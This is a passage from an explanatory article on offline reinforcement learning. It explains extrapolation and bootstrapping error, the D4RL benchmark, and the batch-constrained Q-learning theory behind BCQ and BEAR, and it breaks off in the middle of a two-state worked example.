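# BCQ and BEAR: Keeping Offline Reinforcement Learning Close to Its Data

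## Learning a policy from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, also called batch reinforcement learning, a program learns to make sequences of decisions from a fixed record of past decisions, without trying anything out itself. The record might hold a hospital's treatment histories or the logs of a robot arm, and the aim is a decision rule that does better than whoever made the original decisions. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which Scott Fujimoto, David Meger and Doina Precup introduced in 2018, and bootstrapping error accumulation reduction (BEAR), which Aviral Kumar, Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2019, are two early deep-learning algorithms for this setting. Both restrict the learner to actions similar to those in the record, because ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed record tends to assign high values to actions that nobody tried.

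### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$, an agent takes an action $a$, and the environment returns a numerical reward $r$ and a new state $s'$. For a simulated walking robot, the state might be the joint angles and speeds, the action the torques on the joints, and the reward the distance covered in that step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In each state, it gives each action a probability or, if it is deterministic, picks a single action.

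The agent's goal is a high return, the sum of rewards over time with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. After about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, a reward's weight has fallen to roughly 37% (Anzalone, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*), so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the agent looks about 100 steps ahead.

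### The Q-function and the Bellman backup

The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. Since a return is one reward plus the discounted return from the next state, the Q-function obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s',\, a' \sim \pi(\cdot|s')}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big]$$

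The expectation averages over the next states the environment may produce and the actions $\pi$ may take there. A Bellman backup computes the right-hand side of this equation from the current estimate and stores the result as the new estimate of the left-hand side. Repeating the backup for every state and action converges on the true $Q^\pi$, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) derives the field's main algorithms from this property.

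Q-learning skips the separate policy and estimates the value of acting as well as possible. For each observed transition $(s, a, r, s')$ it moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Suppose a transition has a reward of 1, the discount is 0.9, and the current estimates for the two actions available in the next state are 5 and 8. The Q-learning target is $1 + 0.9 \times 8 = 8.2$. The calculation doesn't use the action the agent took next, so Q-learning can use data from any source. But the 8 is an estimate, and if it is too high, the error passes into $Q(s,a)$. Training an estimate on targets that contain the learner's own estimates is called bootstrapping.

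Tabular Q-learning, which stores one value for each state-action pair, reaches the optimal values if every pair recurs indefinitely (Shao, 2025, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*). A fixed dataset doesn't meet this condition for any pair it lacks.

Large problems need a neural network $Q_\theta$ in place of the table. Training minimises the squared gap $(Q_\theta(s,a) - y)^2$ over transitions drawn at random from a store of past experience, the replay buffer. Because the target $y$ depends on the same network, every update also changes the target. The usual fix is to compute the values in $y$ with a target network, an older copy of $Q_\theta$ that training refreshes only occasionally, say every 1,000 updates, so that the target stays fixed between refreshes.

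### Actors and pairs of critics

The maximum over $a'$ is easy to find when there are four actions to compare, but when an action is a vector of continuous torques, each target would need its own search for the action with the highest Q-value. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) avoids this search by training a second network, the actor $\mu(s)$, to output an action directly. The Q-function, now called the critic, scores that action, and gradient ascent adjusts the actor's parameters to increase $Q(s,\mu(s))$. In the target, $\mu(s')$ replaces the maximising action.

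In the general actor-critic recipe of Levine and colleagues, the actor's update draws states from the buffer but ignores the recorded actions. This matters a great deal for offline learning because the actor is trained only on the critic's estimates, and nothing in the update ties it to the actions in the data.

That opinion is often too high. A critic's errors run in both directions, but an actor that climbs the critic will settle where the errors happen to be positive, and bootstrapping then copies the inflated value into other targets. Twin delayed DDPG (TD3), an earlier algorithm by Fujimoto and two co-authors, trains two critics and uses the smaller of their values:

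$$y = r + \gamma \min\big(Q_1(s',a'),\, Q_2(s',a')\big)$$

A bad action then looks good only if both networks overrate it. This works less well where neither network has seen relevant data, since both may be wrong in the same direction. TD3 also updates the actor less often than the critics and adds a little noise to $a'$ so that the critics do not fit narrow spikes in the value estimates. Soft actor-critic (SAC), another common algorithm for continuous actions, also has two critics, and its actor gets a bonus for keeping its choices random.

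### Off-policy learning and offline learning

Q-learning, DDPG, TD3 and SAC are off-policy algorithms, so they can learn from actions that another policy chose. They normally still collect data during training. The current policy acts, its transitions join those of earlier policies in the replay buffer, and the algorithm trains on the mixture. If the critic overrates an action, the agent soon tries it and gets less reward than predicted, and the new transition corrects the estimate.

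In offline learning, the learner trains on a dataset collected once beforehand, and the policy runs in the environment only after training has finished. In code, this only requires filling the buffer in advance and setting the number of new steps to zero. Levine and colleagues prefer the word "offline" to "batch" because "batch" can also describe an algorithm that alternates between collecting a block of data and learning from it. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the classical version of the problem as one that treats the learned policy as final, with no later chance to fix errors through interaction.

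Off-policy algorithms sometimes succeed under these conditions. QT-Opt, a Q-learning system for robotic grasping, learned effective strategies from about 500,000 logged attempts, though further practice on the robots improved it considerably.

The case for offline learning is strongest where trial and error is dangerous or expensive. No hospital would let a half-trained policy treat patients, but hospitals already have records of what doctors did and what happened next. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used one such database, MIMIC-IV, to learn steroid dosing for adults with sepsis. They divided each patient's stay into 24-hour steps and checked the result on a second database. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and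 colleagues (2025) did similar work on diuretics for patients short of breath. They warned that earlier clinical studies often used strategies that can produce overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations. In robotics, the motive is to reuse old data. A robot that has learned many skills has already collected a lot of data, and a new skill may only require recombining parts of it.

Offline algorithms cannot remove some limits of their data. If the data don't cover the high-reward parts of a task, the learner may have no way to find them. The data may also omit whatever drove the decisions. In Shao's example of airline tickets, holidays raise both prices and sales, so a learner without calendar data may treat higher prices as a cause of higher sales. BCQ and BEAR both assume that the recorded state is complete, and staying close to the data does not prevent this mistake.

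### The behaviour policy and two kinds of shift

The behaviour policy, $\pi_\beta$, is the rule that chose the actions in the dataset. It is often unknown, and it may be a mixture of policies, such as those of several doctors or of one learning program at many stages of its training.

The simplest way to use such data is to imitate it. Behaviour cloning trains a network to predict the logged action from the logged state, as in supervised learning, and ignores the rewards. It uses no critic or bootstrapping, so inflated values cannot arise. However, cloning often cannot beat the behaviour policy, which makes it a poor choice for data from non-experts, according to *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Offline reinforcement learning may do better because it can join pieces of different trajectories. If one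 trajectory runs from A to B and another from B to C, backups can carry the value of C back to A, and the learned policy can go from A to C even though no logged trajectory does.

To improve on the behavior in the dataset, though, a policy has to act differently. This causes distribution shift, a mismatch between the states and actions in the dataset and those the learned policy would produce.

During training, distribution shift affects only the actions, because every state that the actor or critic processes comes from the dataset. Each target evaluates the critic at a logged next state $s'$ and an action $a'$ chosen by the learned policy. If the behaviour policy would rarely or never take $a'$ in $s'$, then $a'$ is an out-of-distribution action, and the dataset has little or no data to correct the critic's estimate of its value.

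At deployment, the shift is in the states. The policy's actions lead it to states the dataset does not cover, where its training is little help in choosing what to do. Behaviour cloning has this problem even with perfect data. Levine and colleagues restate a result for a learner that sees the optimal action in every recorded state and errs with probability $\epsilon$ on similar states. Over $H$ steps, the best available bound on its expected mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states and further mistakes. If the learner could visit states under its own policy and receive correct labels there, the bound would grow only as $H\epsilon$. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, these expressions give 10 and 0.1 mistakes.

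Keeping the policy near $\pi_\beta$ limits the shifts in both states and actions, at least in principle. The theoretical guarantee for states is weak. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another) between the two policies is at most $\epsilon$, the bound on the divergence between the states they visit is on the order of $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, which multiplies $\epsilon$ by 10,000 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The benefit for actions is much more direct, since the critic never has to evaluate unfamiliar actions if the policy picks only familiar ones.

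### Support and density

A policy constraint is any rule that keeps the learned policy near the data, which can mean close to the behaviour policy's density or within its support. The density is how probable the behaviour policy makes each action, and the support is the set of actions it takes with more than negligible probability. Suppose that in some state the logged drivers braked 90% of the time, steered 10% of the time and never accelerated, and that steering was the best action. Both constraints rule out accelerating, but a density constraint also keeps the learned policy close to the 90/10 split, so it must still brake most of the time, while a support constraint lets it steer every time.

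For a finite list of actions, Levine and colleagues write the support version as the total probability that the learned policy gives to actions the behaviour policy almost never takes:

$$D_{\text{support},\varepsilon} = \sum_{a:\ \pi_\beta(a|s) \le \varepsilon} \pi(a|s)$$

The best possible score is zero, and the score does not depend on how the policy spreads its probability over the remaining actions. The threshold $\varepsilon$ defines "almost never". In practice $\pi_\beta$ is unknown and each state may appear in the log only once, so an algorithm has to estimate the support from samples, which is much harder than it looks from the formula.

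### Benchmark datasets and the normalised score

Judging an offline policy from logs alone is unreliable. A 2017 advertising contest tried this on a very large dataset, and the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) therefore built their benchmark, *D4RL*, on simulators. The learner trains on a fixed dataset, and the finished policy is then run in the simulator. Much of the evidence on BCQ and BEAR comes from D4RL's locomotion tasks, in which simulated bodies called Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d must move forward. Each dataset's name describes its behaviour policy.

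| Dataset | Where the actions come from |
|---|---|
| random | A policy with random initial parameters |
| medium | One partly trained SAC policy, after its training stopped early |
| medium-replay | Everything in the replay buffer up to the moment training reached the medium level |
| medium-expert | Equal parts expert data and data from a weaker policy |
| expert | A fully trained policy |

The random and medium sets contain a million transitions each and the medium-expert sets two million. The medium-replay sets are much smaller, with about 200,000 transitions for Hopper and 100,000 for each of the other two environments. They are also the most mixed, because their behaviour policy kept changing during data collection. A medium or expert set contains only a narrow range of actions in each state.

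Raw returns differ enormously between tasks, so papers report a normalised score:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}$$

A score of 0 corresponds to the average return of uniformly random actions, and 100 to the return of a reference expert. On HalfCheetah, the expert is an SAC agent trained online that earns 12,135, while random actions earn roughly −280. Behaviour cloning on the medium data earned 4,196, a score of 36.1. Scores can go above 100 or below 0. Behaviour cloning on Hopper's medium-expert data scored 111.9, and SAC trained offline on HalfCheetah's medium data scored −4.3, worse than acting at random.

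A score of 100 also means different things for different groups of tasks. For the locomotion tasks it is the score of a trained agent, but for some mazes it is an estimate of the highest possible score, so an average over the whole benchmark combines scores measured on different scales. Tuning is another problem, because earlier studies had chosen their settings by running candidate policies in the simulator, which a truly offline user could not do. Fu and colleagues responded by designating some tasks for tuning and reserving others for the final evaluation.

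## How values of unseen actions corrupt learning

A critic trained on a fixed dataset returns a value for any action, including actions not in the dataset. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) introduced the term extrapolation error for the unrealistic values that result. The error enters through the Bellman target, $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where the learned policy picks $a'$. If the dataset has nothing similar to $(s',a')$, the estimate $Q(s',a')$ is unreliable, and training on this target passes its error to $Q(s,a)$, even though $(s,a)$ is in the dataset.

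### Three sources of extrapolation error

The most obvious source of error is absent data. A network estimates the value of an unfamiliar state-action pair by generalising from the pairs it trained on, and if none of those pairs are similar, the estimate can be arbitrarily wrong. Nothing in the network's output shows whether the data support the estimate.

Missing data can mislead a learner even when every recorded action is optimal. Fujimoto and colleagues constructed a tiny problem in which the agent is always in state $s_0$ or $s_1$ and can choose action $a_0$ or $a_1$ in either one. The agent earns a reward of 1 for taking $a_1$ in $s_0$ and nothing otherwise. The dataset contains only the optimal behaviour, which is to take $a_1$ in $s_0$ and $a_0$ in $s_1$, alternating between the two. Fujimoto and colleagues applied kernel-based reinforcement learning, an older method that values an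 action by averaging its recorded outcomes in similar states. With a discount of 0.99, the method correctly values the two recorded state-action pairs at about 50.3 and 49.7. But the dataset records $a_1$ only in $s_0$, so the method also assigns 50.3 to $a_1$ in $s_1$, where that action earns nothing. The resulting policy takes $a_1$ in both states, which is not optimal.

Another source of error is a biased estimate of the environment's transitions. The Bellman equation averages over every next state that could follow an action, while the algorithm averages over only the next states recorded in the dataset. If a treatment works half the time and the dataset contains two patients who both recovered, the algorithm computes the treatment's value as if recovery were certain. This bias affects logged actions too, so avoiding unseen actions does not remove it. It disappears for logged state-action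 pairs in a deterministic environment, because each pair has only one possible outcome. In a problem small enough for a table, an exact formula gives the error in terms of the difference between the real and recorded transition probabilities.

The remaining source of error is a mismatch in training weights. The critic's loss weights each state-action pair by its frequency in the data, so a pair that makes up ten of a million transitions contributes almost nothing, even if the learned policy always chooses that action in that state. Reweighting the loss towards the learned policy's choices could reduce this mismatch, but it cannot make up for transitions missing from the data. Any dataset therefore allows accurate evaluation of only some policies, and BCQ tries to choose among those.

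### How backups accumulate the error

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, the BEAR paper, tracked the error over repeated backups. Write $Q_k$ for the estimate after $k$ rounds, $Q^*$ for the true optimal values, and $\mathcal{T}$ for an exact Bellman backup that maximises over next actions. Two quantities matter:

$$\zeta_k = |Q^* - Q_k|, \qquad \delta_k = |\mathcal{T}Q_{k-1} - Q_k|$$

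The total error $\zeta_k$ is the distance from the truth. The Bellman error $\delta_k$ is the amount by which the latest round of training missed its own target. Since an exact backup leaves $Q^*$ unchanged, the triangle inequality gives

$$|Q_k - Q^*| \le |Q_k - \mathcal{T}Q_{k-1}| + |\mathcal{T}Q_{k-1} - \mathcal{T}Q^*|$$

In the last term the rewards cancel, which leaves $\gamma$ times the difference between two maxima. That difference cannot exceed the largest difference for any single action, so

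$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} \zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\Big]$$

The error at a pair is thus at most the new Bellman error plus the discounted worst error at the next state. (Kumar and colleagues write the maximum outside the expectation, which is equivalent when the next state is certain.)

If the Bellman error $\delta_k$ were at most 0.1 everywhere, the total error would settle at no more than $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$. But training reduces $\delta_k$ only on logged pairs, while the maximum is taken over all actions. With a discount of 0.99, an error of 50 on one unseen action can contribute 49.5 to the error one step earlier and still about 45 ten steps earlier.

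In *Data-driven deep reinforcement learning*, a blog post about the work, Kumar (2019) defined bootstrapping error as the error that backups from out-of-distribution actions introduce into the Q-values. He also pointed out that better optimisation doesn't help. A critic that fits its targets perfectly reproduces their errors, so its training loss can be low even when its values are wildly wrong.

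### Why maximisation turns error into overestimation

The recursion bounds errors in both directions, but overestimates do more damage than underestimates because the maximum usually selects an overvalued action and ignores an undervalued one.

The maximum comes out too high even when the errors average out to zero. Suppose four actions are each worth exactly 10 and their estimates are 9, 9, 11 and 11. The average estimate is correct, but the maximum is 11. Thrun and Schwartz showed in 1993 that, with $m$ actions and random errors spread uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, a Q-learning target comes out too high by up to

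$$\gamma\epsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

With ten actions, errors of up to 1 and a discount of 0.99, the overestimate is 0.81 per backup. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that overestimation occurs whatever the source of the errors. If all $m$ actions in a state have true value $V$, and their estimates average $V$ with a mean squared error of $C$, the largest estimate is at least $V + \sqrt{C/(m-1)}$.

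They also fitted a polynomial for each of ten actions to the exact action values at a sample of states. The maximum over the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible polynomials passed through all the sampled points but were less accurate between them, and the overestimation grew. An offline critic has a similar problem, because fitting the logged state-action pairs closely does little to constrain its values elsewhere.

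Their remedy, Double DQN, selects the next action with one network and evaluates it with another, so the same error is less likely to affect both steps. It made value estimates on Atari games more accurate and improved scores. Offline learning has a further problem, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), because the action that maximises the estimate may not be in the dataset at all. Neither Double DQN's second network nor TD3's pair of critics helps much in that case.

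With continuous actions, the action with the highest estimated value tends to lie at the edge of the permitted range. In *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), the average size of the logged actions was about 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum, but the actions with the highest Q-values almost always lay at the boundary. A standard neural network becomes roughly linear far from its training data, so if its value estimate is rising where the data stop, it keeps rising until the range ends.

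Online, the agent corrects these mistakes by acting on them and observing the results. Fujimoto and colleagues note that the error can even be useful online, because it leads the agent to try actions it knows little about. Offline, the actor keeps choosing the overrated action and the critic keeps using its value in targets, but no new data is collected to correct the estimate.

### A worked example

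In one example, a single state $s$ has one logged action, which earns a reward of 0 and leads back to $s$. All other rewards are also 0, so every true value is 0. The critic initially values the logged action at 1 and, because of how it generalises, always values one unseen action at 1.1 times the logged action's value. The discount is 0.99.

The target for the logged action uses the higher of the two values:

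$$y = 0 + 0.99 \times 1.1 \times Q(s,a_{\text{logged}}) = 1.089 \times Q(s,a_{\text{logged}})$$

Each round multiplies the value by 1.089. The last column of the table shows what the value would be if the target could use only the logged action.

| Round | Logged action | Unseen action | Logged action, with no unseen action in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.089 | 1.198 | 0.99 |
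| 10 | 2.35 | 2.58 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 71 | 78 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 5,044 | 5,549 | 0.37 |

The initial value of 1 was also wrong, but without the unseen action it decays towards the true value of 0. With the unseen action, it is above 5,000 after 100 rounds, although there is no reward. The value grows whenever the discount times the ratio exceeds 1. At a discount of 0.99, a ratio of 1.02 is enough, though the value then reaches only about 2.7 after 100 rounds. At a discount of 0.9, a ratio of 1.1 gives a factor of 0.99, so the value shrinks.

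The fixed ratio is an assumption, but real critics behave in a comparable way. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, call the mechanism self-excitation. Let $x$ be a logged pair and $x^*$ the next pair in its target. A training step that raises the value at $x$ also moves the value at $x^*$, because both depend on the same weights. Write $G(x,x)$ for the effect of the step on $x$ itself and $G(x^*,x)$ for its effect on $x^*$. The target runs away from the estimate when

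$$\gamma\, G(x^*,x) > G(x,x)$$

In the worked example, this condition becomes $0.99 \times 1.1 > 1$. For a whole dataset, Yue and colleagues instead test the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that combines these effects for all logged pairs.

Changing a network's value at one point can change its value at a distant point even more. In a two-layer network with two inputs, changing the value at (0.1, 0.2) changed the value at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. Yue and colleagues used steps 450 to 500 of a diverging run to correctly predict that the network would break down at step 605. Higher discounts made divergence more likely, as the example suggests. Their analysis leaves out the slowly updated target network that practical algorithms use. It also assumes that the policy's chosen actions settle down during training, which they observed but could not fully explain. Layer normalisation, which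 rescales the signals inside the critic, reduced the distant effects and kept the values stable.

### Three DDPG experiments on Hopper

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions, could learn offline in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In each of three experiments, one DDPG agent collected the data. Another, with different initial weights, trained on that data and acted in the environment only for evaluation.

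| Experiment | Data | Outcome for the offline agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | All 1 million transitions from the first agent's training, with heavy exploration noise (scale 0.5) | Worse than the collecting agent, with very unstable values |
| Concurrent | Both agents train at once for 1 million steps from the same growing buffer, and only the first adds to it (noise scale 0.1) | Worse in every trial, with diverging values |
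| Imitation | 1 million transitions from a trained expert | Values diverge quickly and the agent fails to learn |

The experiments used five random seeds, with the policy scored every 5,000 steps over ten episodes without exploration noise. A check of the critic compared its predicted values with the returns from running the offline agent's policy from 100 sampled state-action pairs. Results on other simulated robots followed the same pattern.

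Offline training had the best chance of success on the final buffer, because its heavy noise was meant to produce a wide variety of states and actions. The imitation data were high quality but narrow. The expert took few bad actions, so the critic had little evidence that they were bad, and the offline agent soon moved to actions the expert would not have taken.

The concurrent experiment isolates the problem best. The two agents use the same algorithm and train on the same data as it arrives, but only the agent that acts learns the task well and keeps stable value estimates. Neither the quality of the data nor the order of collection can explain this difference. When the acting agent overrates an action, it tries that action, and the correction goes into the shared buffer. The offline agent started from different weights and overrates different actions, so most of the corrections in the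 buffer don't address its errors.

DDPG did learn offline in two much smaller tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, from only 5,000 steps of random actions. Random actions cover nearly everything in such small problems, so DDPG has few unseen actions to overrate.

### SAC on expert HalfCheetah data

Kumar and colleagues ran a similar test with SAC, an actor-critic algorithm that rewards randomness in its choices. They trained it offline on expert datasets of different sizes from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The returns were negative despite the expert data, while the Q-values were so large that the paper plots their logarithms.

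In some runs, performance got worse as training went on. Overfitting does not seem to explain this, because it usually eases with more data, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 samples did not fix the problem. The extra samples came from the same expert, so they added few examples of the actions the critic was overrating. According to Kumar, some runs diverged while another settled on wrong values, so a stable critic can still have wrong values.

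Data from a random policy caused much less trouble. TD3, the actor-critic algorithm with paired critics, often did well on it without any constraint, even though the random policy itself performed badly. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the uniformly random policy giving every action the same probability, so that no action is out-of-distribution. Training failed far worse on the expert data, which is good evidence for their diagnosis.

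### Whether bootstrapping is the cause

All of these runs combine unseen actions with bootstrapping, so they don't show the separate effect of each. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari games with Double DQN, using an "active" agent that acts and a "passive" agent that only trains. The passive agent again generally did much worse. After 100 million training steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average, yet the passive agent strongly overestimated some values in only about 12 games.

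They then trained the passive agent on targets from the active agent's networks. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent still failed to learn effectively on all but the easiest games. In a stricter test, they copied a trained agent, froze the original, and trained the copy on the original's new data. Although the copy started with good weights and data from its own policy, its performance collapsed, even when the training targets were the actual returns in the data, with no bootstrapping. The network predicted returns well for common actions but poorly for rare ones, and overestimating a few rare actions was enough to ruin the policy.

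Ostrovski and colleagues concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the failure but does not cause it. They attribute the failure to how networks extrapolate from a narrow dataset, and this error can persist even with unlimited data of the same kind. In their experiments, the passive agent got worse when trained for more updates, but did relatively better when the active agent took more random actions, which broadened the data's coverage. Ordinary algorithms have also done well on Atari with the far more diverse data of an entire training run.

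Letting the passive agent collect some of its own data helped most. When 10–20% of its training data came from its own actions, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, found something similar for DreamerV3, which learns a model of the environment and trains its policy inside that model. On 31 tasks, agents trained on another agent's data tended to do worse. In a simple maze, the places along the active agent's final route had appeared in its data a median of 650 times, compared with 54.5 and 37 times for the routes of two offline agents. Adding new interaction equal to 6% of the offline dataset restored performance. The problem also affects model-based methods, because a policy can exploit errors in a learned model much as it exploits errors in a Q-function.

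### Where the two accounts agree and differ

Fujimoto's and Kumar's groups explain the failure in the same way. The learning target uses the estimated value of an action that the data do not cover, maximisation tends to select estimates that are too high, and an offline learner never collects the transitions that would correct them. Both groups conclude that the learner should restrict its choice of actions. Newer work still starts from the same explanation of the failure. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, proposes computing targets from actions whose values are less uncertain.

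The two terms differ in scope, though. Extrapolation error includes biased transition estimates and poor training weights, which can also affect actions in the data. Bootstrapping error refers only to out-of-distribution actions and emphasises how error accumulates. The Atari results favour Fujimoto's emphasis on the origin of the error, at least for discrete actions. They do not contradict the BEAR recursion, because its Bellman error $\delta_k$ can be large on unseen actions before backups spread it. The spreading matters more in the continuous-control runs, where values grew without limit.

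The two accounts also lead to different constraints on the policy. Fujimoto and colleagues want the policy to visit states and actions that resemble those in the dataset, so they consider where an action leads as well as whether it resembles those in the data. Kumar and colleagues restrict only the actions and leave direct constraints on states to future work. They also prefer a support constraint to a density constraint.

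## Batch-constrained Q-learning in a finite problem

When a problem has finitely many states and actions, a table can store every Q-value, and updating one entry doesn't change the others. Fujimoto and colleagues used this case to calculate extrapolation error exactly and to find the policies that avoid it. Their algorithm, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQL), is ordinary Q-learning, except that it considers only the actions the dataset contains for each state. BCQ, the deep-network algorithm, approximates BCQL in problems too large for a table.

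### The problem that the dataset describes

Suppose Q-learning trains on a fixed dataset $\mathcal{D}$, drawing logged transitions uniformly at random. It then solves a slightly different decision problem from the real one. Call the real problem $M$ and the substitute $M_{\mathcal{D}}$. Both have the same states and actions, but the transition probabilities in $M_{\mathcal{D}}$ are the frequencies in the data:

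$$p_{\mathcal{D}}(s'|s,a) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the pair $(s,a)$ appears in the dataset, and $N(s,a,s')$ is the number of those times the next state was $s'$. If $(s,a)$ never appears, the formula would divide by zero, so $M_{\mathcal{D}}$ instead moves the agent to an extra terminal state, $s_{\text{init}}$, and gives a reward equal to the table's initial value for $(s,a)$.

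By Theorem 1, Q-learning on $\mathcal{D}$ converges to the optimal value function of $M_{\mathcal{D}}$. Drawing logged transitions at random produces each next state with probability $p_{\mathcal{D}}$, so training on the dataset is equivalent to acting in $M_{\mathcal{D}}$. Training never updates an unseen pair, so its value stays at its initial estimate, which the reward at $s_{\text{init}}$ reproduces in $M_{\mathcal{D}}$. The standard convergence proof for Q-learning then applies, provided the learning rates $\alpha$ add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number (the Robbins–Monro conditions), as they do for $\alpha = 1/n$ at the $n$th update.

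An untried action keeps the initial value the programmer gave it. An initial value of zero is harmless if all rewards are positive, because untried actions then look worse than logged ones, but it makes them look better if all rewards are negative.

### An exact equation for the error

For a given policy $\pi$, let $Q^\pi$ be its true Q-function and $Q^\pi_{\mathcal{D}}$ its Q-function in $M_{\mathcal{D}}$. The tabular extrapolation error is the difference between them:

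$$\epsilon(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)$$

Writing out the Bellman equation for each Q-function and subtracting gives a recursion:

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \big(p_M(s'|s,a) - p_{\mathcal{D}}(s'|s,a)\big)\Big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\, Q^\pi_{\mathcal{D}}(s',a')\Big) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p_M(s'|s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\, \epsilon(s',a')$$

The first term is the error at $(s,a)$ caused by the gap between real and recorded transition probabilities, weighted by the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The second is the discounted error from later states. The equation holds exactly for one fixed policy, whereas the BEAR recursion is an upper bound for backups that maximise over actions.

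In the earlier example of a treatment that works half the time, both recorded patients recovered. If recovery gives a reward of 1, failure gives 0, and the episode then ends, the error is $(0.5 - 1) \times 1 + (0.5 - 0) \times 0 = -0.5$. The error is negative because the value estimated from the dataset is too high. With a discount of 0.9, an earlier decision that always leads to this treatment has an error of $-0.45$, even if the data describe that decision perfectly.

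To get one number for a whole policy, Fujimoto and colleagues average the size of the error over the states and actions the policy actually reaches:

$$\epsilon^\pi = \sum_s \mu_\pi(s) \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, |\epsilon(s,a)|$$

where $\mu_\pi(s)$ is how often the policy visits $s$. Errors on pairs that the policy never reaches don't count.

By Lemma 1, evaluation is exact ($\epsilon^\pi = 0$) for all reward functions if and only if $p_{\mathcal{D}} = p_M$ at every state-action pair the policy reaches. If the probabilities match, the first term of the recursion is zero everywhere along the policy's path, so the second term has no error to pass back. The converse depends on considering all reward functions, because wrong probabilities may cause no error under one particular reward function (if every reward and initial value is zero, for instance) but will cause an error under some other.

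In a random environment, matching the probabilities exactly may take infinitely many samples. In a deterministic one, a single recorded transition is enough.

### BCQL and its guarantees

The algorithm relies on two definitions. A policy is batch-constrained if every state-action pair it reaches is in the dataset. A dataset is coherent if it contains an action taken from every non-terminal state that its transitions lead to. A dataset of complete trajectories is always coherent, but one with trajectories cut short by a time limit may not be, because the last state of such a trajectory can lack a recorded action.

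By Theorem 2, in a deterministic problem, $\epsilon^\pi = 0$ for all reward functions if and only if $\pi$ is batch-constrained. This is because one logged transition is enough to determine the true outcome of a state-action pair, while for an unseen pair $M_{\mathcal{D}}$ has a transition to $s_{\text{init}}$ that the real problem lacks. If the dataset is coherent and contains the start state, at least one batch-constrained policy exists. Such a policy can take any logged action in the start state. Coherence guarantees that the next state also has a logged action, so the policy can keep choosing logged actions until the episode ends.

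BCQL searches among these policies by restricting the maximum in the Q-learning update:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'\,:\,(s',a') \in \mathcal{D}} Q(s',a')\Big)$$

The final policy also chooses only among logged actions, picking the one with the highest value in each state. Without coherence, some next states would have no logged actions to maximize over.

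By Theorem 3, BCQL converges to the true optimal values $Q^*$ if the learning rate meets the usual conditions and every state-action pair recurs indefinitely. With unlimited data, the dataset contains every transition, so the constraint excludes no action and BCQL is identical to Q-learning.

Theorem 4 shows that in a deterministic problem with a coherent dataset, BCQL converges to the best batch-constrained policy, meaning one whose value is at least that of any other batch-constrained policy at every logged pair. The proof uses the earlier results that Q-learning finds the optimal values of $M_{\mathcal{D}}$ and that, in a deterministic problem, $M_{\mathcal{D}}$ agrees with $M$ on every logged pair. Batch-constrained policies use only those pairs, so the best of them in $M_{\mathcal{D}}$ is also the best in $M$. The theorem requires sampling the logged transitions repeatedly, which is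 easy to arrange, but it doesn't require the data to cover the whole problem.

### The two-state example

The two-state problem from the previous section makes the difference concrete. Its only reward is 1 for taking $a_1$ in $s_0$, and its dataset records only the optimal alternation between $a_1$ in $s_0$ and $a_0$ in $s_1$. The two unrecorded actions leave the state unchanged. With a discount of 0.9 instead of 0.99, the values of the logged pairs satisfy

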